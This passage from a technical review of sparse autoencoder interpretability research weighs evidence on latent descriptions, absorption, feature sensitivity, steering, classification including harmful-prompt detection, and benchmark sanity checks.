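Weak firings may also explain a puzzling result about expert descriptions. In a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three ways of describing latents from Gemma 2 2B. Interpretability researchers used Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting latents, where they could try out their own prompts and steer the model. A language-model agent had similar tools. The third method was Delphi, software from the research group EleutherAI that carries out the standard procedure. The average scores for 27 latents were:

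| | Detection | Fuzzing | Average, including a text-similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

The experts had the best score on only one latent. An expert described another latent as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This description scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

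Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts' descriptions are better and that the scoring penalises their caveats. The experts tried to cover the weaker firings, which make up over 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strongest ones. This made their descriptions longer and more careful, which may have made them harder for a language model to apply. The study by Paulo and colleagues gives this some support. Human descriptions scored about as well there as those by language models, which suggests that the experts' way of writing may have been the problem.

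Alternatively, some of the experts' descriptions may have been wrong. A description that covers more of a latent's firings should help a capable reader predict them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did all the scoring, and Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the descriptions by their own criteria, without independent raters. The experiment shows that expert judgement and the automated score can differ sharply, but not which is right.

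Their review of Delphi's output is more informative. They read its descriptions of 50 latents and found fault with 19. Seven were too narrow or too broad, and another seven described the input when the latent was about the network's next output. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of these three used 89 words where "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough.

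Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that splitting and absorption limit how well any description can score, though they call their evidence weak. They report no absorption measurements. The best score from any method averaged 92% for five latents that fire mostly on a single token and 77% for five that fire across many tokens. This difference could simply mean that responses to single words are easier to describe.

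### Why absorption escapes these tests

In the toy model of absorption, the parent latent has 100% precision and 80% recall. In intruder detection, the four passages where it fires therefore all contain the parent feature, and the fifth passage is almost certainly about something else. The latent can get a perfect score even though it misses 20% of the cases it should cover.

Detection also tests passages on which the latent does not fire, so it can in principle register a missed case. Suppose the description is "starts with S" and the latent fails to fire on a test passage containing "short". The language model will predict that it fires, and the error will count against the description's precision, even though it comes from the latent's failure of recall. However, test passages rarely contain such missed cases.

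Suppose a feature occurs in 1% of passages and its latent misses a fifth of them. The missed cases are 0.2% of the passages on which the latent does not activate. If each test includes nine such passages chosen at random, a missed case will appear about once in 55 tests. With 15 passages per test, these cases lower the average score by about 0.1 percentage points, even though the latent's recall is only 80%. That loss would be well within the margin of error in the comparison by Jin and colleagues.

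Paulo and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so random passages where a latent doesn't fire can't show whether it responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest choosing harder passages, on which latents with similar decoder directions fire. In the toy model, this would select passages where the absorbing latent fires, but it could still miss cases like "short", where the two latents' directions are much less alike.

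None of these tests checks whether a dictionary has separate latents for the parts of a composed concept. A latent that fires only on blue squares scores well because its description is short and accurate and an intruder is easy to spot, even if the dictionary has no separate latents for "blue" and "square".

### Feature sensitivity

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test whether latents fire when they should. They collect 15 passages on which a latent fires and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar passages. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new passages on which it fires. For example, a latent for watermelons should fire on a new sentence about a watermelon-eating competition.

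The language model sees only the passages. In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave it automated descriptions, and the new passages then triggered the latents less often. They think some descriptions were too general.

They first applied the method to a dictionary of about a million latents from Gemma Scope. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent fires reliably. But those 82 are only 6% of the 1,347, so Parkhamchuk and Payne are wrong to cite the study as showing that most interpretable latents have poor sensitivity.

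Across all the latents tested in this dictionary, sensitivity had a correlation of 0.24 with the interpretability score. The standard composition score averages the highest similarity between each latent's decoder direction and any other. Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.06 with this similarity, so latents that look composite by that measure were about as sensitive as the rest.

Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. At each size, sensitivity was higher when more latents were active. Absorption follows the same pattern, and Tian and colleagues describe it as a special case of poor sensitivity.

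Absorption can't be the whole explanation, though, because sensitivity also declined with dictionary size in all seven SAE designs tested from SAEBench, including the Matryoshka SAE, whose absorption score hardly worsens as the dictionary grows. Larger dictionaries may contain more latents that activate only under narrow conditions, which are hard to infer from 15 examples.

Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable passages, so Tian and colleagues ran a blinded check with human annotators, at least one of whom was an author. The annotators saw several passages on which a latent fires and one additional passage, and rated how well the additional one fitted. They did this for 102 passages, all for latents with high interpretability scores:

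| Additional passage | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the latent, but the latent did not fire | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
| Real passage on which the latent fires | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Written for a different latent | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Human readers found the passages that failed to trigger a latent almost as suitable as those that did. This is the most direct human evidence that latents with clear meanings sometimes fail to activate on text that fits those meanings, whatever the cause.

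The comparison between dictionary sizes is less reliable because it leaves out many latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and latents that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 51% of the latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% in the million-latent ones. The results therefore apply to common latents that need little context.

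The method may also underestimate absorption, because the new passages are modelled on cases the latent already covers. A latent for "starts with S" that never fires on "short" provides no examples containing "short". The parent latent from the toy model would have a sensitivity of 80% if the new passages used words beginning with S in their natural proportions, but it could score nearly 100% if they stayed close to the examples.

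### Human studies of image models

Researchers have run larger human studies on image models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues trained SAEs on six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026). For each latent, participants saw nine images that strongly activate it, heatmaps of where it responds, and a synthetic image designed to activate it.

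In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the latent to respond. Random clicking scores 50 on average, and the six models' median scores ranged from 71 to 86. In the other task, they described the latent in their own words, and the researchers used CLIP, a model that compares text with images, to measure how well each description matched the relevant parts of the images. The models ranked similarly on the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.84.

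The two older models, trained to classify labelled images, did better overall than the four newer general-purpose ones. Neither human score correlated significantly with the models' performance at classifying images, labelling regions or separating objects. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent.

That claim is stronger than six models can support, since with so few models a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlation between the description scores and performance at labelling regions was −0.77, and both correlations with image classification were also negative. The data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong trade-off. The human scores were much higher for models whose latents respond to small, well-defined areas, with correlations of 0.91 for clicking and 0.99 for describing.

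Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about their descriptions of latents from DINOv2, the model with the lowest score on the clicking task and the second-lowest on the description task. Studies that ask people how plausible a description seems could have the same problem.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test. In that test, people see images that strongly activate a unit and images that hardly activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Replacing the strongly activating images with uninformative ones should have reduced accuracy to 50%, but it was 53% for one network and 60% for another, because people could use the images that hardly activate the unit to rule out the wrong answer. The original scores were 80% and 83% respectively, so correcting for this reverses the order of the two networks.

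People may also find an intruder even if they can't say what the other four passages have in common. Paulo and Belrose accept this because they consider a latent interpretable if people grasp its meaning intuitively.

Having people check for cases where a unit should fire but does not is expensive, because most randomly chosen images are irrelevant. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to choose the most informative images, which cuts the number needed by a factor of about 13. It also uses a statistical method to combine unreliable ratings, which cuts the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together, these methods make an evaluation about 40 times cheaper.

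In its main study, *Beyond Top Activations* evaluates five description methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. Raters mark which images contain the described concept, and the researchers compare the answers with the neuron's activations over its whole range. The study cost $720, or 72 cents per neuron-description pair. The researchers found that methods using only the strongest activations tend to produce descriptions that are too specific. They studied neurons rather than SAE latents, but the same approach could measure recall for latents, because raters also label images that don't activate the unit.

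*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses existing human labels from two datasets. One records 312 attributes of birds, such as the pattern on the breast, and the other records the objects in everyday photographs. For each label, Klotz and colleagues find the latent whose firing matches it best by F1 score, which penalises a latent for missed cases. They also try groups of up to three latents, treating a group as active when any member fires. The groups matched the labels better than single latents did in every SAE design tested.

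But groups of latents can hide absorption. In the toy model, the parent latent alone has an F1 score of 0.89. Adding the child latent that absorbed it raises the score to 1, which a parent latent without gaps would also get. The increase in score from one latent to a group would be more informative, although it would combine the effects of absorption and splitting. A group of only three latents would also recover little of a feature that dozens of latents had absorbed, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues found for first letters.

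A latent can match a label without representing it, for example by responding to a background that often appears with the labelled object. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as whether a bird's breast is plain or spotted, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly.

For TopK SAEs trained on the bird images, the match with human labels improved as dictionaries grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. For the everyday photographs, the two measures were almost unrelated across SAEs when groups of latents represented the labels, and negatively related when single latents did. Klotz and colleagues recommend using moderate dictionary sizes and both tests. Their largest dictionary had 4,096 latents, while Jin and colleagues compared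 absorption in dictionaries 16 times as large.

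## Whether interpretable features are more useful

A latent that people can describe accurately may still have little practical use. Researchers mainly want latents for steering a model's output, classifying its inputs, and discovering patterns that nobody has labelled. These uses rely on different parts of an SAE. Steering adds a latent's decoder direction to the activations, whether or not the latent would have fired. Classification needs the encoder to activate the latent on all relevant inputs. Discovery only needs latents to fire often enough for a researcher to notice a pattern, which they can then check by other means.

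### Steering and the interpretability score

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs, which span three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE has a dictionary of about 16,000 latents. The interpretability score is the detection score from SAEBench. For the steering score, the researchers amplified 100 latents from each SAE, one at a time, while the model answered ten instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the latent's concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

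The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.298 means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

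The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. At an L0 of about 50, tau was 0.54, so the two scores ranked 77% of pairs in the same order. Tau fell to 0.35 at an L0 of 80 and 0.18 at 160 and 320, and it was slightly negative at 520 and 820. With only 15 SAEs at each level, only the correlation at an L0 of about 50 is statistically significant. Tau averaged 0.17 across the six levels, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore arise because sparser SAEs do better on both scores.

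Many latents hardly affect the output, so the researchers also looked for a way to pick out the ones that do. They amplified each latent and measured the change in what they call token confidence, calculated from the probabilities p of the k most likely next tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

Suppose k = 2 and the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 50% and 30%, so that C is 0.95. If amplifying a latent changes these to 90% and 5%, C rises to 1.55, a change of 0.60. The paper treats lower values of C as more confident, although in this example the more confident prediction has the higher value. This doesn't affect the method, which uses only the size of the change. The researchers ranked latents by this change, tried several subsets and kept the one that steered best for each SAE.

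Average steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Some of this gain may come from choosing the subset after seeing how well it steered.

According to the paper's abstract, the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes after this selection. But the figure behind this claim, −0.069, is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage *gain* from selection. It shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection helps, but leaves open whether interpretability predicts steering scores after selection. For example, if selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40, the more interpretable SAE still steers better, even though its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%.

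### Simple baselines on AxBench

Even the selected latents score poorly on the scale from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which goes up to 2. *AxBench* compares SAEs with simpler ways of steering a model and detecting concepts. For each of four SAEs, it takes 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and uses texts that a language model wrote with and without each concept. Detection scores are AUCs, the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

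| | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent that the description came from | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
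| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, beat SAEs on both tasks. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction.

The table also shows that a method can be good at detecting a concept without being good at producing it. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than SAEs. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose a better latent for each concept, SAE detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The low score for ordinary SAE detection is therefore due in large part to descriptions that don't fit their latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the Neuronpedia descriptions often focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

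### Choosing better latents

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench used the wrong latents. A latent's description usually covers the inputs that activate it, but steering depends on how its decoder direction changes the output. To estimate this effect, the paper applies the network's final prediction step directly to the decoder direction and takes the 20 tokens it most promotes. It then amplifies the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checks how likely the top-ranked of these tokens becomes, which gives an output score between roughly 0 and 1. A separate input score measures how often the tokens that most strongly activate the latent are among the same 20.

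Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in early layers tended to have high input scores, and those in late layers high output scores. For example, one latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. At high strength, it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it makes the model write fluent sentences about hair.

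Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. Compared with the original benchmark, the average score rose from 0.191 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.470 in layer 31, closing 86% and 75% of the gap to LoRA. Prompting still scored higher, at about 1.07 in both layers.

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement from choosing latents. But its unfiltered latents already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so much of the improvement came from other differences in the procedure, especially in layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the baselines were scored on all 500. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't skip it when the dictionary has no suitable latent.

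The token-confidence method improved on this output score. The gain is about 30% when calculated from the average scores for the three models, but the abstract of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports 52.52%.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) fixes the descriptions instead. Jørgensen and Hansen ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched latents to tags by a modified F1 score. They dropped latents with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but as an overall method it still did worse than prompting. Removing the output-score filter changed the results only modestly, so latents with accurate descriptions of their inputs often had the matching effect on the output.

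This is evidence that interpretable features can be useful for steering when their descriptions are accurate. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that the dictionary represented best, and tags are easier to work with than many Neuronpedia descriptions. Prompting scored higher in their study too. Their results at high and low L0 were similar, which conflicts with the earlier finding that the link between interpretability and steering is strongest in sparse SAEs.

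Steering with more latents doesn't reliably help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents, and steering didn't improve steadily under any of them as more top-ranked latents were added. Beyond some number, latents with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

Simple directions also remain competitive with SAE latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 2026 benchmark in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 on the activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two tests used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

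### Which fault matters for steering

Absorption should have little effect on steering by adding a latent's direction. In the toy model, the parent latent's decoder direction is still exactly f, so adding it produces the parent feature on any input. The child latent's direction also contains some of the parent, but this does little harm because the child implies the parent.

Jørgensen and Hansen's matching score gives some indirect support for this. They set it to penalise false alarms much more than misses. For a tag on 1% of posts, one false alarm counts as much as about ten misses. A latent can therefore match a tag well while missing many of its posts, and the latents chosen this way still steered well.

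Composition should matter more. Suppose someone wants to add one unit of "blue" but the dictionary has only "blue square", with direction (blue + square)/√2. Adding 1.41 units of that direction adds one unit of "blue" but also one unit of "square", and any other strength also adds the two equally.

The steering studies did not measure either fault, and the little evidence on composition is discouraging. C²R had a much lower composition score than BatchTopK but did no better on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute can be changed without affecting others. The composition score may be too crude to identify the latents that cause side effects.

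Removing a concept does depend on low absorption, because setting a latent to zero changes nothing where absorption has already switched it off.

### Classification on 113 datasets

The strongest evidence on classification comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which collects 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, detecting ungrammatical sentences and telling whether a person is a basketball player. Other researchers have since built a probing benchmark from these tasks.

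They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took its activations at the last token. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained directly on the activations.

When many methods are tried, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and picks the one that does best on validation data. They compared the practitioner's performance on new data with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

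They had expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, where a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents might be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed systematically from the training data, ordinary logistic regression usually did better than SAE probes. The main results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B.

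Kantamneni and colleagues also examined Anthropic's earlier finding that SAE probes had a slight advantage when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in a text. On 60 of the tasks, switching from the last token to this method raised the share on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share dropped to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

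Lamsiyah and colleagues raise the same issue in their 2026 survey, noting that a later study with positive results for SAE classifiers compared them with baselines that saw only the last token. They don't attribute the whole disagreement to the choice of baseline, because the studies also differ in data and methods. For a known target, they recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe.

In AxBench, the best SAE latents, chosen with labelled texts, detected concepts with an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.914 for a classifier that only counted words. The concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, which should have given the SAEs an advantage.

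### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task directly relevant to safety. These results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority. The task was to recognise prompts in which a user asks Gemma 2 9B for something harmful, even if a jailbreak (text designed to get around the model's safety training) disguises the request. The researchers also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

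Smith and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and contained jailbreaks the probes had not seen. A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new distribution. The best single SAE latent did not fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new distribution, which was the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

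They suggest several possible explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few of the network's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. The SAE might have learned the right concepts in a distorted form, or missed some of them. Or its latents might represent accidental patterns in the training data just as well as they represent the real signal.

### Is absorption to blame?

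Absorption could produce this pattern of good results on familiar data and bad results on new data. The toy model's parent latent has a recall of 80%. Used alone as a classifier, it has an AUC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, because its output is the same for the cases it misses as for inputs without the feature. If these child cases make up 80% of the positive examples in a new dataset, the AUC falls to 0.6.

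Adding the child latent to the probe would fix this, but only if the training data contains enough child cases for the probe to select it. A linear probe on the activations doesn't have this problem because the parent's direction is present in every case.

In one failure that Kantamneni and colleagues studied, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after they translated the test texts into French. They tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent responded more weakly to all of them than to English and not at all to French. The latent clearly lacks recall, but this would count as absorption only if another latent carried the "living room" direction on the French text, which they did not check. The SAE might instead have learned only the English phrase, not a general concept.

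Their other results provide little evidence that absorption was the main problem. They compared eight SAE designs on the same tasks, including the Matryoshka SAE, which has much less absorption than most of the others. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Dictionary size also made little difference, although absorption usually gets worse in larger dictionaries. SAEs with a higher L0 produced better probes, as expected if absorption were the problem, but this could also be because they preserve more of the information in the activations. These tests are weak because a probe with 16 or 128 latents can include some of the absorbing latents, which would hide the damage.

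Smith and colleagues listed absorption among the flaws of SAEs but did not measure it. When they trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its AUC on the new distribution was 0.048 lower than with the original activations. Absorption can't explain this loss, because in the toy model it leaves the reconstruction perfect, so the SAE must have discarded some information about harmful intent. Absorption could still contribute to the rest of the sparse probes' shortfall.

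Low absorption should therefore matter most for classification, but neither study shows that absorption caused the failures. Composition should matter less here because a probe can combine the latents for "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" to detect blue, provided that it can use enough latents and the training data contains all three.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputes that these experiments reveal much about SAEs. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks argued that even a flawless decomposition might not help a sparse probe generalise better than an ordinary one. On this view, the experiments test the hypothesis that classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts, which might be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that a practically useful method should work on tasks people care about, and that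 such a large gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts.

Another commenter pointed out that the network's concept of "harmful intent" may differ slightly from the dataset's. A latent that captured the network's concept perfectly would then score worse than a probe trained on the dataset's labels. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

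### Discovering what nobody had labelled

Ordinary probes need labels, so they can't search for a pattern that nobody has thought of. An SAE is trained without labels and offers thousands of candidate patterns. This helped Smith and colleagues while they were preparing their experiment. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and removed this and other accidental differences. The cleaner data probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates what SAEs contributed.

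Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find problems in two of their datasets. One latent could tell human text from ChatGPT's because it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many labeled correct in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of that dataset's labels. Where they differed, the single latent matched the vote better than logistic regression did. But logistic regression also revealed both problems when the researchers looked at the texts it responded to most strongly.

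Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turn this kind of search into a general method for analysing text. They run documents through Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest value that each of about 65,000 latents reaches in each document. The documents can come from any source, including other AI models, because the aim is to understand the text rather than the model processing it.

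One method compares two sets of documents by finding latents that fire in many more documents in one set than in the other. The top 200 latents get new descriptions, which a language model summarises as hypotheses, and another model checks each hypothesis against the texts. For example, the method found that the share of answers that clarified ambiguities was 20 percentage points higher for Grok-4 than for other leading models. It found larger differences than language models that compared the texts directly, and cost between an eighth and a half as much.

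They also searched for pairs of latents that fire in the same documents more often than chance predicts, ignoring pairs with similar descriptions. As a test, they hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, while a language model given all the texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

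On real data, the same method revealed a quirk of Tulu 3, an open model trained from Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 of its training examples, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompt correlated with a latent for "hope" in the response. Many of the solutions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language model used as a baseline had missed this correlation. Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test what Tulu 3 had learned. It used the phrase for mathematics problems that had several parts and featured a character, and sometimes for coding problems of the same form. Llama's own chat version never used the phrase.

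### Why unreliable latents can still help

Jiang and colleagues list absorption among the weaknesses of their method, but it should matter much less here than in classification. Suppose a property appears in 30% of one model's answers and 10% of another's, and its latent misses a fifth of cases. The latent then fires on 24% and 8% of answers. With 1,000 answers from each model, the difference of 16 percentage points is still about ten times its standard error. The researcher can then measure the true frequencies with a language model or by hand, so the final result doesn't depend on the latent's recall.

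Using the highest value in each document also helps. If a property occurs three times in a document and the latent misses each occurrence independently with a probability of 20%, it misses the document less than 1% of the time. But absorption is systematic, so a latent that always fails on the word "short" will miss a document that repeats "short" three times. If such cases are common in only one of the datasets, they can hide a real difference or create a false one. Checking the hypotheses catches false ones, but it can't recover true ones that the SAE never suggested.

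Composition does limited harm for a similar reason. A latent for "blue square" may suggest too narrow a hypothesis, but a researcher who reads the texts can broaden it. Jiang and colleagues note that the concepts behind their correlations were often broader than the individual latents. Discovery therefore doesn't require low absorption or composition, although both can reduce the number of patterns found.

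Other methods also compete with SAEs at discovery. In model auditing, investigators try to find out what is wrong with a model without being told. Marks reports that in one auditing game with a deliberately flawed model, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. Another participant in the discussion sees SAEs as similar to clustering, in that they are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not necessarily better than methods that need neither access to the model's internals nor compute-heavy training.

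Marks thinks that discovery accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and that most of the rest would come from controlling a model's reasoning when no data isolates the unwanted part. For example, suppose a classifier predicts professions by relying on gender, and gender and profession go together in all the training data. Labels alone can't separate the two, but a person could read the latents' descriptions and remove the latents about gender. Marks and colleagues showed this on a dataset of biographies, although deleting gendered words later turned out to work well there too. Unlike discovery, this use depends on low absorption, since an absorbed gender feature would still influence the classifier through latents whose descriptions don't mention gender.

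## Tests of the metrics against random baselines and known features

Much of the evidence for preferring one SAE design to another comes from benchmark scores. If a score is to show that latents are proper units, an SAE that has learned no features should score clearly worse than one that has. The score should also rise as an SAE better recovers the true features of artificial data, where researchers know what those features are. Two studies from 2026 ran these checks on the standard scores, and several scores did badly.

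### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, begins with artificial data. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 features, drawn from a set of 3,200 with random directions. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

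When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200), while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred on one input in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in this version, and TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7–9%.

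The second result, unlike the first, is less bad than it looks, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% make up about 99%.

The data are very crowded, though. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 produce a false signal of about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 along the direction of an absent one. With 3,180 absent features, about 40 will match the activation better than a typical present feature does. An encoder that relies on dot products would therefore pick many wrong latents even with a perfect dictionary. But TopK learned the right directions from the same data, so crowding can't fully explain the other designs' results. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit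 on the number of active latents per input allows fewer alternative solutions.

Training settings may also matter. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the more structured artificial data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The average similarity between true features and their nearest latents was 0.31–0.50 for the three weaker designs and 0.64–0.83 for TopK. A later study used the benchmark's recommended settings and found values of 0.56–0.79 for five designs, including the three weaker ones. The two studies match latents to features differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

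Tests of this kind also rely on the list of true features being the only good one. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, gives a counterexample from a task in which GPT-2 Small must predict which of two people receives something. Changing a name means changing one feature in one description of the activations and two features in another. Both descriptions are sparse and almost equally useful for controlling the network, but a single feature from one may not resemble any feature in the other.

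### Three partly random autoencoders

For Gemma 2 2B, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues used controls instead. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12, along with three baselines that learn only in part:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random decoder directions and trains the encoder.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps its random encoder rows and trains the decoder and the firing thresholds.
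- The *soft-frozen decoder* trains everything, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

One of the tests, RAVEL, measures how cleanly an SAE can edit facts. For example, it encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" as latents, learns which of Tokyo's latent values to copy into Paris, and decodes the result back into the network. After a good edit, the network's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of *cause* (how often the targeted attribute changes) and *isolation* (how often the other attributes stay the same).

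The results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 were:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the SAEs), probing (0.69 and 0.72) and editing (0.73 and 0.72). But the baseline scores for probing and editing come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but was poor at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but was weaker at probing.

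The frozen encoder, the only baseline in which random numbers determine what each latent responds to, did much worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, while the soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88.

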